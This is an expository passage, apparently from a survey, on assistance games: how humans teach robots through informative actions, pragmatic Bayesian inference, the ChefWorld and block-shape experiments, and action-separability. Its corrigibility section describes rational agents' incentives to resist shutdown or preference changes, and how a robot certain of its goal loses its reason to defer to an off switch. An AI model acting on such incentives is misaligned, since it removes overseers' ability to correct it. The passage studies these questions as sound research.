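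In an example they illustrate, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there. The robot learns where that area is and little else. The instructive human visits both of the good areas, and the robot's estimate of the whole map improves. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

| Features | Demonstration | Robot's regret | Distance between true and inferred weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
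| 3 | expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With three features, the instructive demonstration removed almost all of the regret. With ten, it reduced the regret by nearly three quarters. The robot still estimated the weights θ poorly, but it had learned enough to behave well in most places.

These numbers measure only the gain, because regret here covers what the robot does after the demonstration and leaves out any reward the human gave up while steering. Another reviewer wondered whether the advantage came from allowing the human only one path. That seems plausible for part of the advantage, since an expert who gave several demonstrations from different starting squares would show the robot more of the map without taking any inefficient steps.

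### How much noise the robot should expect

How much a human can teach the robot through her actions depends on what the robot assumes about people. In maximum-entropy inference, the parameter λ sets how close to optimal the robot expects her behaviour to be. At λ = 0, the robot assumes that her path has nothing to do with her goal, so it learns nothing from it. At very high values, it assumes that she will take only the best path, so she can't show it which of several goals with the same best path is hers.

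In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ and found that the robot's regret was lowest at an intermediate value, where the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour. On the map with two good places, a robot that expects some noise expects the human to spend more time at the second place the more she values it, so it can infer how good that place is from the time she spends there.

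This experiment changed what the robot expected from a human who was trying to inform it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) instead studied people who make real mistakes and aren't trying to inform anyone, while a robot that knows what kind of mistakes they make observes them. They prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can reveal the goal completely where perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing. Suppose one of two actions is better under every goal, but by a margin that depends on the goal. A perfectly rational person always takes the better action, while a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes the worse one, and more often when the margin is small. A robot that watches her for long enough can work out the margin from how often she does this.

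In their driving simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, and the robot had to infer which. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so her driving gave the robot almost no information (0.004 on a scale where full knowledge would be 1.386). A driver who planned only three steps ahead gave it 0.696, because when she cared enough about speed she went off the road to overtake the car in front. Her mistakes informed the robot, but they would be a dangerous way to teach it on a real road. A human who is trying to teach can choose to depart from the best action only when the information is worth the reward she gives up.

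### What people do when they are showing

The navigation experiment used a simulated human, and the reviewer who asked about the different actions also wanted more realistic evidence. Real people may not behave like the instructive human. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that a near-optimal demonstration may be easier to give than an optimal lesson, because a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task. The payoffs in the paperclip game don't include this effort. Acting informatively gains only 0.27 there, so even a little effort spent working out when to do it could cancel the benefit.

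Some evidence comes from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study that dates from 2016. People recruited online moved around a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the showing group earned a bonus based on how well a partner would do after seeing their path. Two of the goals had several equally short routes, some of which were easier to confuse with a route to another goal. On average, the showing group took the more telling route in 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group, even though arriving at the goal would have been enough to identify it. The showing group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model had not predicted.

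A second experiment with 58 people came closer to an apprenticeship game. Each of the three tile colours was either harmless or carried a two-point penalty for crossing, and the participants knew which were which. Those in the showing group earned their own points plus whatever another person would win on a different grid after watching them. They wandered across several harmless colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the points they won themselves. Harmless tiles carried no penalty, so a detour over them could be informative without lowering the demonstrator's score.

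The researchers then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every path as an attempt to do the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the showing group's paths. People can therefore produce useful instructive demonstrations without much coaching, at least on small grids with simple rules. The experiments are weaker evidence about what people would do when informing the robot means giving up reward, because most of the informative behaviour in them involved little or no loss of reward.

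### When learning is itself the objective

Researchers in *optimal teaching*, or machine teaching, also study how to choose examples for a learner, but there the teacher's objective is the learning itself. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), for instance, the teacher picks from each batch of data the example that should bring the learner's parameters closest to the correct ones. An assistance game has no separate reward for learning, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe efficient learning as a property of good play in their game rather than its goal.

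Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations D from which a robot can learn to act nearly as well as the teacher:

$$\min_D\;|D|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Loss}(\theta,\hat\theta)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here θ̂ is the robot's estimate after seeing D, and the loss is the reward it gives up by acting on that estimate. The teacher chooses which demonstrations to give, but each one follows an optimal policy, so she never takes a worse action to inform the robot. In one example, a six-cell grid has white and grey squares, and the best policy from the top right corner goes around a grey one. A path from another corner is consistent with grey and white squares being equally bad. The path from the top right rules this out and gives the robot as much information as the full policy would.

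Brown and Niekum choose demonstrations by treating each one as ruling out some possible reward functions. The problem then resembles *set cover*, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible, and a simple greedy method gives a good approximation. They criticise an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes that adds demonstrations to shrink the range of possible reward functions, because a small range doesn't guarantee a small loss. Their own limit on the loss brings them closer to an assistance game, but they still measure the teacher's effort by the number of demonstrations rather than by the reward a human in an assistance game gives up while acting.

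The two objectives can lead to different behaviour even in the paperclip game. If the human only wanted the robot's estimate of θ to be as accurate as possible, she would divide the range into equal thirds and make one of each in the middle third. The expected squared error of the robot's estimate would then be 1/108, compared with 1/48 after an expert demonstration. But the average total would be 68.11, below the 69.00 that an expert achieves without trying to teach, because the robot would choose the best batch less often. When θ is just above 1/3, for example, the robot would make the mixed batch, worth 50, although the staples batch would be worth almost 60.

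## How the robot reads actions that were chosen to inform it

A *literal* robot interprets every action as an expert demonstration, while a *pragmatic* robot expects the human to be *pedagogic*, meaning that she considers the robot's belief when she chooses an action. In the paperclip game, both robots would make the same batches, so the improvement over an expert demonstration comes entirely from what the human does.

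In other tasks, the pair's success depends on how the robot interprets the human's actions. Suppose a cook wants a sandwich or a soup, with equal probability, and adds one ingredient before her helper finishes the dish. Bread goes into both dishes, but tomatoes go only into the soup. If she ignores what the helper will learn, she may pick either ingredient at random to start a soup, so bread leaves him only two-thirds sure that she wants a sandwich. If she considers what he will learn, she should start a soup with tomatoes, because bread would mislead him. Once she does this reliably, he can take bread to mean that she wants a sandwich, which gives her even more reason to start a soup with tomatoes. Her best choice therefore depends on how he interprets her actions, which should in turn depend on why she chose them.

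### Closing the circle

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, write the two dependencies as a pair of equations. A teacher knows a concept h and chooses an example d, from which a learner has to infer h:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha},\qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h).$$

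The teacher favours examples that make the learner confident of the right concept, and α measures how strongly she favours them. The learner applies Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice rule as the likelihood. A solution is a *fixed point*, a teacher's rule and a learner's rule that each follow from the other.

One way to find a fixed point is to begin with a teacher who picks at random among the examples that fit. Work out what a learner should conclude from her examples, then what a teacher should show that learner, and repeat until nothing changes. With α = 1, the cook and her helper go through these rounds:

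| Round | Chance that she starts a soup with bread | His belief in "sandwich" after bread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| n | 1/(2n) | 2n/(2n + 1) |
| limit | 0 | 1 |

At the fixed point, bread identifies the sandwich perfectly, although it goes into both dishes. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) describes a case with the same structure, in which the learner reasons that the teacher must mean the first concept because otherwise she would have picked the other example. If the teacher is less careful, her choice never identifies the dish with certainty. With α = 1/2, the rounds settle at a 1/3 chance that she picks bread for the other dish and a belief of 3/4 that bread means the sandwich.

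The fixed point replaces the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs with two rules that must be consistent with each other. Shafto and colleagues add that people don't have to work through the rounds in their heads, because the model describes only where the reasoning ends. There may be several fixed points, and the starting rule determines which one the rounds reach.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, point out that when all concepts and all examples are equally likely beforehand, the procedure just rescales the columns and rows, in turn, of a table showing which examples fit which concepts. They see this as a way to make a shared convention more effective without agreeing on a code in advance.

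The two sides need to start from nearly the same table. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, prove that the differences between their final rules shrink to nothing as the differences between their starting assumptions do. A small difference can still have a noticeable effect. If the helper thinks that tomatoes fit a sandwich one-hundredth as well as they fit a soup, while the cook thinks they don't fit a sandwich at all, then after bread his own rounds leave him 10/11 sure of a sandwich, but she expects him to be certain.

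Many models stop after a round or two of reasoning about the other person. In the model that Ho and colleagues used for their showing experiments, the demonstrator plans for an observer who thinks she is just doing the task. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues later modelled how people interpret such demonstrations as well as how they plan them. Yuan and colleagues designed a learner who reasons one level deeper than the demonstrator in the showing experiments, since he allows for a teacher who takes him to be naive. They stop there because they think people reason to about this depth. According to Wang and colleagues, stopping early can leave the plans far from optimal and makes them more sensitive to mistakes about the other person.

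### How people read a teacher's examples

Shafto and colleagues tested their model on 73 students with a *rectangle game*. The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points, which the computer labels as inside or outside it. The learner sees only the labelled points and has to guess the rectangle. If the learner expects the teacher to mark two opposite corners, only the tightest rectangle around the two points fits. Opposite corners are the best points to mark if the teacher expects the learner to draw that rectangle. With random points, a learner would need six particular ones to be certain.

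Eighteen of the students taught before they learned. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points they marked were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were close to the rectangle's edge. In the learning task, they and 26 others guessed rectangles from points that the researchers said a teacher had chosen to help them. Given two inside points, both groups tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners. The remaining 29 students, who chose which points to ask about, did not. Given one point inside and one outside, only the students who had taught first favoured the corners, so practice as a teacher may make someone better at interpreting a teacher's choices.

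The students who chose their own points also saw different points from the others, which could account for some of the difference. Another experiment avoids this problem by varying what people were told about the source of the examples separately from the actual source. Eighty-four people saw three lines as examples of a made-up category and judged whether lines of other lengths belonged to it. Earlier participants acting as teachers had chosen some of the sets of three, and the rest were random. People who were told that a teacher had picked the lines judged the category to be narrower, whether or not a teacher had really picked them.

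### From teaching to helping

Shafto's teacher cares only about what the learner believes, whereas the human in an assistance game wants to get something done. Shafto's teacher is already Boltzmann-rational, because raising a probability to the power α is the same as taking the exponential of α times its logarithm. Her payoff is the logarithm of the learner's belief in the right concept. Fisac and colleagues keep this form of choice rule but replace that payoff with Q, the total reward the pair can expect.

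Their solution consists of four equations. The first two are the ones we met earlier, the human's choice rule, πH ∝ exp(βQ), where a higher β makes her choices more reliable, and the robot's Bayesian update, b′ ∝ πH b. The third is the robot's own choice. It doesn't know θ, so it picks the action with the highest average Q over its belief and over her likely replies:

$$\pi_R(s,b)=\arg\max_{a_R}\sum_{a_H,\theta}Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

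The fourth is a Bellman equation, which splits Q into the reward now and the value of what follows:

$$Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)=u(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)+\gamma\,E\left[Q\big(s',b',a_H',\pi_R(s',b');\theta\big)\right].$$

Here s′ is the next state, b′ is the robot's belief after seeing her action, and a_H′ is her next action, which again follows the first equation.

Suppose the cook's helper is a robot, and the right dish is worth 1 and any other result 0. Suppose also that the robot makes a sandwich after bread and a soup after tomatoes. If the human wants soup, Q is then 1 for tomatoes and 0 for bread, and the values are reversed if she wants a sandwich. With β = 5, she picks the better ingredient with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or about 0.993. By Bayes' rule, the robot is then 99% sure she wants a sandwich after bread and 99% sure she wants soup after tomatoes, so making those dishes is its best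 choice, as assumed. The pair succeeds 99% of the time. If the human ignored what the robot learns from her choice, she would start a soup with bread half the time, and the pair would succeed only about 75% of the time.

When the two dishes are equally likely at first, a literal robot also makes a sandwich after bread, so the gain again comes from the human. But suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that the human wants soup. After bread, a literal robot still gives soup a 60% chance, so it makes soup. A human who wants a sandwich can't get one, because adding tomatoes would ruin it. After the same slice of bread, a pragmatic robot is 98% sure that she wants a sandwich.

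### Why the value function enters the belief update

In an ordinary POMDP, the observation probabilities don't depend on the plan, so the planner can calculate how each observation would change the belief without knowing the value of any belief. In the equations of Fisac and colleagues, the probability of the human's action depends on Q, so how the robot should interpret the action depends on how it can respond. Suppose the robot could no longer finish a soup. A human who wanted soup would expect no benefit from either ingredient and would have no reason to prefer tomatoes, so bread would again be only weak evidence for a sandwich.

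Planning can still work backward from the last step, as in a POMDP, because the planner has already computed the values of later steps when it reaches an earlier one. At each step, however, it has to find Q together with the human's choice rule and the robot's update. Lazarski and Fisac call this a pragmatic-pedagogic Bellman recursion. It is demanding for the human too because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, she has to know the robot's value function.

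Using Q also limits what is worth teaching. Shafto's teacher gains from any increase in the learner's confidence, even from 98% to 99%, but the human in an assistance game gains only if the increase leads the robot to act better. For example, after she makes two staples in the paperclip game, she doesn't care whether the robot puts the mean of θ at 0.25 or 0.22, because the robot will make staples either way.

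### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. A soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach. A salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The pair earns a reward only by completing the recipe the human has in mind, and she doesn't tell the robot which one it is.

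In one scenario the human wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup and helps her finish it. The literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal, never works this out. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the two robots interpret them differently.

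They also solved games with four recipes in which the robot starts with no idea which one she wants. The table gives the probability that the pair cooks the right one:

| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At β = 2.5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot do about as well as a literal robot does with a perfectly rational expert. At β = 1, neither pair does much better than guessing, because the human is so noisy that she often fails to send the signal she intends. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the best action is at most e^β times as likely as another. That limit is 2.7 at β = 1, 12 at β = 2.5 and 148 at β = 5.

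These humans are simulated, and in the right-hand column they follow the rule the robot assumes. The figures therefore measure the value of the equilibrium if people act as it prescribes.

### How doing nothing can mean "sandwich"

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) derive a much faster way to solve such games and use it on a larger version of the cooking problem. In this version, a sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and a soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. On each turn, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and the pair earns a reward of 1 if it ends up with exactly the right ingredients.

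The robot starts with meat in both of the solutions being compared. In the literal solution, the human chooses at random among the ingredients her recipe needs. If she wants a sandwich, she adds meat or bread, and if she wants soup, she adds meat, bread or tomatoes. Tomatoes tell the robot that she wants soup, but it sees them only one time in six. Otherwise it sees an ingredient that both recipes share, and the probability it assigns to the sandwich rises only from 1/2 to 3/5. If it then picks the more likely recipe, it is right whenever she wants a sandwich but only a third of the time when she wants soup, which is two-thirds of the time overall.

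In the optimal solution, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. A cook working alone would never wait, because it only delays the meal. With a helper, she can sometimes wait and still get her meal in time. Suppose each player has two turns, as in a small pilot study that Malik and colleagues ran. After the robot has added meat, three turns remain, counting the human's first. A sandwich needs only two more units, both bread, so she can skip a turn. A soup needs three, so she has to act at once if she wants one. If she waits, the robot can conclude that she doesn't want soup, and both players then add bread.

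Doing nothing is informative only because the robot knows what the human would have done if she had wanted the other recipe. A literal robot cannot use the signal, because it expects an expert to add something whichever recipe she wants. Bread could also signal a sandwich, as in the smaller example, if both players knew that a soup would always begin with tomatoes. Malik and colleagues prefer the wait because an ingredient is more likely to confuse the robot.

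When the comparison was repeated with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair prepared the right recipe every time, while the literal pair failed up to half the time. The more recipes share an ingredient, the less the robot learns when an expert adds it.

Another of their simulations, with four recipes, helps separate the human's contribution from the robot's. When the human was a rational expert and the robot expected one, the pair succeeded 70% of the time. When the human was pedagogic and rational, they succeeded every time, even if the robot still expected a rational expert. As in the paperclip game, her choice of action was enough on its own. The robot in this simulation began with no preference among the recipes, whereas in the ChefWorld scenario it began with the wrong preference and had to read her actions pragmatically to correct it.

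## When one human action can settle the robot's uncertainty

In the cook's kitchen, a literal robot that began 75% sure the goal was soup was still 60% sure after the cook added bread. Lazarski and Fisac show more generally that when the same action is best for several goals, there is a limit to how confident a literal robot can become after seeing it, however rational it assumes the human to be. They also describe a class of assistance games in which a pragmatic robot learns the goal from a single action, and the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

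### Four levels of reasoning

Where Fisac and colleagues looked for a fixed point, Lazarski and Fisac build up the reasoning in four levels and stop.

| Level | Player | What this player assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | a human acting alone | nobody else will help |
| 1 | a literal robot | the human is at level 0 |
| 2 | a pedagogic human | the robot is at level 1 |
| 3 | a pragmatic robot | the human is at level 2 |

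Only the level 3 robot ever acts. It simulates the other three levels to work out what the real human's action means.

The level 0 human is the expert demonstrator of earlier sections, with some noise. She picks actions with probability π₀ ∝ exp(β_H Q₀), where Q₀ is what an action is worth if she does the whole task herself. From level 1 up, the players value a pair of actions by Q^O, the reward now plus the most the pair could earn afterwards if the robot knew θ. The literal robot updates its belief b and responds with some noise of its own:

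$$b_1(\theta\mid a_H)\propto \pi_0(a_H\mid\theta)\,b(\theta),\qquad \pi_1(a_R\mid a_H)\propto \exp\Big(\beta_R\sum_\theta b_1(\theta\mid a_H)\,Q^O(a_H,a_R;\theta)\Big).$$

The pedagogic human averages over those responses to value each of her actions, and the pragmatic robot uses her choice rule as its likelihood:

$$Q_2(a_H;\theta)=\sum_{a_R}\pi_1(a_R\mid a_H)\,Q^O(a_H,a_R;\theta),\qquad b_3(\theta\mid a_H)\propto e^{\beta_H Q_2(a_H;\theta)}\,b(\theta),$$

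where the exponential is first rescaled so that her action probabilities sum to 1 for each goal. The pragmatic robot then takes the action with the highest average Q^O under b₃.

Using Q^O means planning as though all uncertainty will vanish after the current step. The same approximation for POMDPs is called QMDP. It is usually too optimistic, but it is exact if the human's next action reveals the goal.

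### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

Suppose there are two possible goals, the true goal θ\* with prior probability b and a rival θ′. A human acting alone has k equally good best actions under θ\* and m under θ′, and the action a is among the best for both. As β_H grows, she spreads her choices evenly over the best actions, so a has probability 1/k under θ\* and 1/m under θ′. By Bayes' rule,

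$$b_1(\theta^*\mid a)\;\to\;\frac{b/k}{b/k+(1-b)/m}=\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k\,(1-b)}.$$

This is below 1 for any b below 1. Seeing a multiplies the odds on θ\* by m/k. If she has the same best actions under both goals, the factor is 1 and the robot learns nothing. In the kitchen, bread was the only way to start a sandwich and one of two ways to start a soup, so the factor was 2. That raised the odds on a sandwich from 1:3 to 2:3, which is the 40% probability the literal robot ended with.

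With more goals, once the human takes a, the robot's belief in each goal for which a is a best action is proportional to the goal's prior probability divided by its number of best actions. If four equally likely goals have one, two, two and three best actions, and a is among them for every goal, the robot's belief in the first goal can rise from 1/4 to at most 3/7.

The limit applies to each action separately. If the human faced the same kind of choice repeatedly, three actions that each doubled the odds would raise the robot's belief from 0.2 to 2/3. But a short task may end before she has made three such choices.

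### Two shapes made of blocks

Lazarski and Fisac work through a task with only a few moves. The human wants one of two Tetris shapes, each made of four blocks, and she and the robot take turns placing blocks. She doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the robot learns nothing from her first block about which one she wants. Both shapes include a block on top of the first one and a block beside it, so the robot can place its first block in either position without ruling out the shape she wants. Suppose it places its first block on top.

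Each player now has one block left. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape, an L, needs one on top and one at the side. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, which gives these totals for the last two blocks:

$$R_{\text{low}}=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{bmatrix},\qquad R_{\text{tall}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows are the human's block (side, then top) and the columns are the robot's, in the same order.

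A human acting alone would continue the low shape with a side block, but could continue the tall shape with either. So k is 1 and m is 2, and if b is the robot's prior belief in the low shape, its belief after a side block can't exceed

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

After the human places a side block, the robot assigns probability p to her wanting the low shape. Adding another side block is then worth 2p to the robot and adding a top block is worth 2(1 − p), so it adds a side block only if p is above 1/2. When b is below 1/3, the ceiling on p is below 1/2, and a human who wants the low shape gets the tall one whichever block she places. If she places a side block, the robot puts one on top. If she places a top block, the robot concludes that she wants the tall shape and adds a side block.

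When b = 0.2, the ceiling is 1/3, so the pair earns 0 if the human wants the low shape and 2 if she wants the tall one, an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot completes the right shape every time, so the pair earns 2.0.

A robot that always placed its last block at the side, without looking at what the human did, could also earn 2.0, because she could finish either shape by placing the other block herself. The pragmatic robot adds a side block after either of her actions, though for a different reason each time, so seeing her action adds nothing to the payoff on this turn. The literal robot loses 0.4 because it misreads her action and responds to it. Earning 2.0 does require the human to plan around the robot. If she worked as though alone, the pragmatic robot would earn only 1.2 on average, less than the literal one.

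The ceiling depends on how the robot counts actions. Lazarski and Fisac count placements that differ only by a rotation or a shift as one action. If the robot counted the four sides of the stack separately, k would be 4, m would be 5, and the ceiling at b = 0.2 would fall from 0.33 to 0.24. The human would be stuck whenever b was below 4/9.

### Why the pedagogic human's preferences separate the goals

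A pragmatic robot can identify the goal if a pedagogic human would choose different actions for different goals. When b is below 1/3, a perfectly rational literal robot gives her no reason to do so, because whatever she does, she earns 0 if she wants the low shape and 2 if she wants the tall one. At b = 0.2, the expert human and the literal robot are therefore already in equilibrium, with an expected reward of 1.6. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, so another round of exact best responses could leave them there.

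Lazarski and Fisac get past this by making the simulated literal robot slightly noisy. Let x be the probability that it adds a side block after seeing one, and y the probability that it adds a top block after seeing one. From the payoff matrices, the human's options are worth:

| Her goal | Side block | Top block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low shape | 2x | −2y |
| tall shape | 2(1 − x) | 2(1 − y) |

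If she wants the low shape, she prefers the side block unless x and y are both zero. If she wants the tall shape, she prefers the top block whenever x is greater than y, which is always the case. After a top block, the literal robot is sure that she wants the tall shape, so it rarely makes a mistake. After a side block, it still has some doubt, so it is more likely to add the block that would spoil her L.

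With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, x is 0.34 and y is 0.12. If the human wants the low shape, the side block is worth 0.68 to her and the top block −0.24. If she wants the tall shape, the side block is worth 1.32 and the top block 1.76. A perfectly rational human always chooses the block worth more, however small the difference, so a side block now always means the low shape and a top block always means the tall one. After either choice, the pragmatic robot's belief in the corresponding shape goes to 1. Lazarski and Fisac compare this convention to a focal point, where the obvious starting point for both players is how a human would act alone.

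If the human is only Boltzmann-rational, the size of the difference matters. This table shows, for b = 0.2, how much better the top block is for a human who wants the tall shape, and how large β_H has to be before she places a side block by mistake only 1% of the time:

| β_R of the simulated literal robot | Advantage of the top block | β_H needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 140 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 10 |
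| 5 | 0.069 | 67 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 1,800 |

A very noisy literal robot responds almost at random, so the human's choice hardly affects it, while a very precise one almost never makes the mistakes that give her a reason to prefer one block. If b is below 1/3, β_H therefore has to rise exponentially as β_R rises to compensate. If b is at least 1/3, the literal robot can be persuaded even without the noise, so she has a reason to separate the goals anyway.

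### Signals that cost nothing

Lazarski and Fisac say that an action has *pedagogic leverage* toward a goal if it is among the pedagogic human's best actions for that goal and none of her best actions for that goal is also best for another. Leverage alone doesn't make the pair optimal, because the action that identifies a goal may be a poor way to pursue it. They therefore also require zero-cost pedagogy, which they define formally: for every goal θ and every action a_H that she would use to signal it,

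$$\max_{a_R}Q^O(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)=V^O(s;\theta),$$

where V^O is the oracle value for that goal. In other words, the signal is also a first move in some perfect plan. A game is *action-separable* at a given state and belief if every goal has an action with leverage and the signals cost nothing.

The theorem is that in an action-separable game, the level 2 human and the level 3 robot form an optimal equilibrium in the limit of perfect rationality. Whatever the goal θ is, the human takes an action that identifies it, so the robot becomes certain of θ and plays from then on as if someone had told it. The action loses no reward, so the pair can still earn the oracle value. No policy pair can exceed that value, so this pair is optimal and therefore an equilibrium.

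The block game passes the test once two blocks are in place. Two side blocks in a row earn the full 2 for the low shape, and a top block followed by a side block earns the full 2 for the tall one. Of the three gains, the gain from telling is zero in any action-separable game, because the robot already learns everything it could use from the human's first action.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The paperclip game isn't action-separable, because each of the human's three actions corresponds to many values of θ and some of her signals reduce the reward slightly. Even so, one round of best responses starting from an expert reached the optimal pair.

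### The algorithm

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response* checks whether a game is action-separable at the current state and belief, and returns the human's signals if it is:

1. Find the best actions for a human acting alone under each goal.
2. For each human action, compute the literal robot's belief in the limit of a rational human, then its noisy response.
3. Use those responses to compute Q₂ for each action and goal.
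4. List the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal. Stop and report failure if an action appears on two lists.
5. Report failure, too, if any listed action makes the oracle value unreachable.

If the check succeeds, the robot needs no further inference. It sees the human's action, looks up the goal whose list contains that action, and follows the plan it would use if it knew that goal.

The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. With 100 goals and 100 actions per player, that is about a million steps. The algorithm also needs Q₀, Q^O and V^O, which requires first solving ordinary planning problems for each goal, but these are much easier than a POMDP because nothing in them is hidden. Fisac and colleagues had reduced the general problem only to a modified POMDP, which leaves it intractable in the worst case.

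### How far the result reaches

An action can appear on only one list, so an action-separable game can't have more goals than the human has actions. With two possible placements, she can distinguish two shapes. With a third shape, at least two shapes would share a placement, and the algorithm would report failure without offering a policy. Lazarski and Fisac call this case *split leverage*. They leave it and a multi-step version of the algorithm for future work.

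In most larger tasks, one human action probably can't settle the robot's uncertainty. Laidlaw and colleagues study an assistant that helps someone build a house in Minecraft, where it watches her outline the foundation and then digs it out. A great many houses could begin with the same block. Even in the two-shape game, the first block can't settle the uncertainty because every placement is equivalent, so the analysis starts from the third block. The uncertainty does no harm before then, because the first two blocks suit both shapes.

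There is little experimental evidence. Lazarski and Fisac computed the beliefs of the literal and pragmatic robots in the block game across a range of priors and values of β_H, and these beliefs match the theory's predictions. No people took part, so the results don't show whether a person who wants an L would place the top block first.

Perfect rationality is a demanding assumption here, especially when the robot starts out nearly sure of the wrong goal. With a prior of 0.01 on the low shape and β_R = 1, a human who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 by choosing the top block. So after a side block, the robot's belief in the low shape rises above 1/2 only if β_H is about 270 or more. With a prior of 0.2, β_H only needs to be about 2.7.

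### In what sense the robot is corrigible

Lazarski and Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible in the block game when b is below 1/3, because no human action will stop it from building the wrong shape. They call the pragmatic robot *corrigible* because the human can convey and achieve either goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski's thesis on the same work, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), explains the word as "responsive to correction". Lazarski and Fisac trace the requirement to Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which warned that if a machine acts too quickly for people to intervene, they had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

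The theorem supports this use of the word, but it applies to only one state and one belief at a time. The human can correct any initial belief only if the game is action-separable at every belief, as the block game is for every b strictly between 0 and 1.

AI safety researchers usually mean something broader by "corrigibility". In *New paper* (2014), which announced a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and his co-authors call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as corrective intervention, despite a rational agent's usual incentives to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. Hudson (2025) applies the term to goals that give an AI no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. The block game has no off switch and the human's goal never changes, so the theorem can't establish this kind of corrigibility. The theorem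 also assumes that her goal is on the robot's list of possible goals. If she wanted a third shape, the robot would read her block as a request for one of the two it knew about.

The reason for obeying differs as well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives deference and access to the off switch their own terms in the agent's utility, with weights large enough that the task reward can't override them. The pragmatic robot has no such terms and follows the human's signal because, given what it assumes about her, doing so earns the most reward.

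A robot's reason to let the human switch it off can disappear once the robot is certain. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* discusses a game in which a robot can either take an action or propose it first, so that the human can switch the robot off. If the robot doesn't know whether the action is worth more than 0 and the human is rational, it does best to propose. If it already knows what the action is worth, it gains nothing by proposing. In an action-separable game, the pragmatic robot becomes certain of the goal after one human action. In the limit its belief is exactly 1, and Bayes' rule can never lower a belief of 1. If the human's hand slipped during that action, nothing she did afterwards would change the robot's belief.

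## Computing the best pair of policies

The one-round algorithm works only when a single human action can identify the goal. For other assistance games, we can hold one player's policy fixed, find the other's best response, and alternate until neither policy changes. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, point out that this produces an equilibrium but not, in general, an optimal pair. In the paperclip game, a search that began at the equilibrium worth 69.03 would stay there, even though another is worth 69.27. To guarantee the best pair, we have to plan for both players together, which can be much harder than planning for one.

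### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a simple-looking problem. A number X₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25. One controller sees X₀ and can shift it to X₁, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the shift. A second controller sees X₁ plus random noise with variance 1 and has to guess X₁, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The controllers share the goal of minimizing the total penalty.

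When a single controller faces linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normal noise, its best policy is linear, meaning that each action is a fixed multiple of its estimate. Linear policies do badly in this problem. Zhu and Başar (2026) calculate in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the best linear policy has a cost of 0.96, only slightly less than the 0.9615 from leaving X₀ alone.

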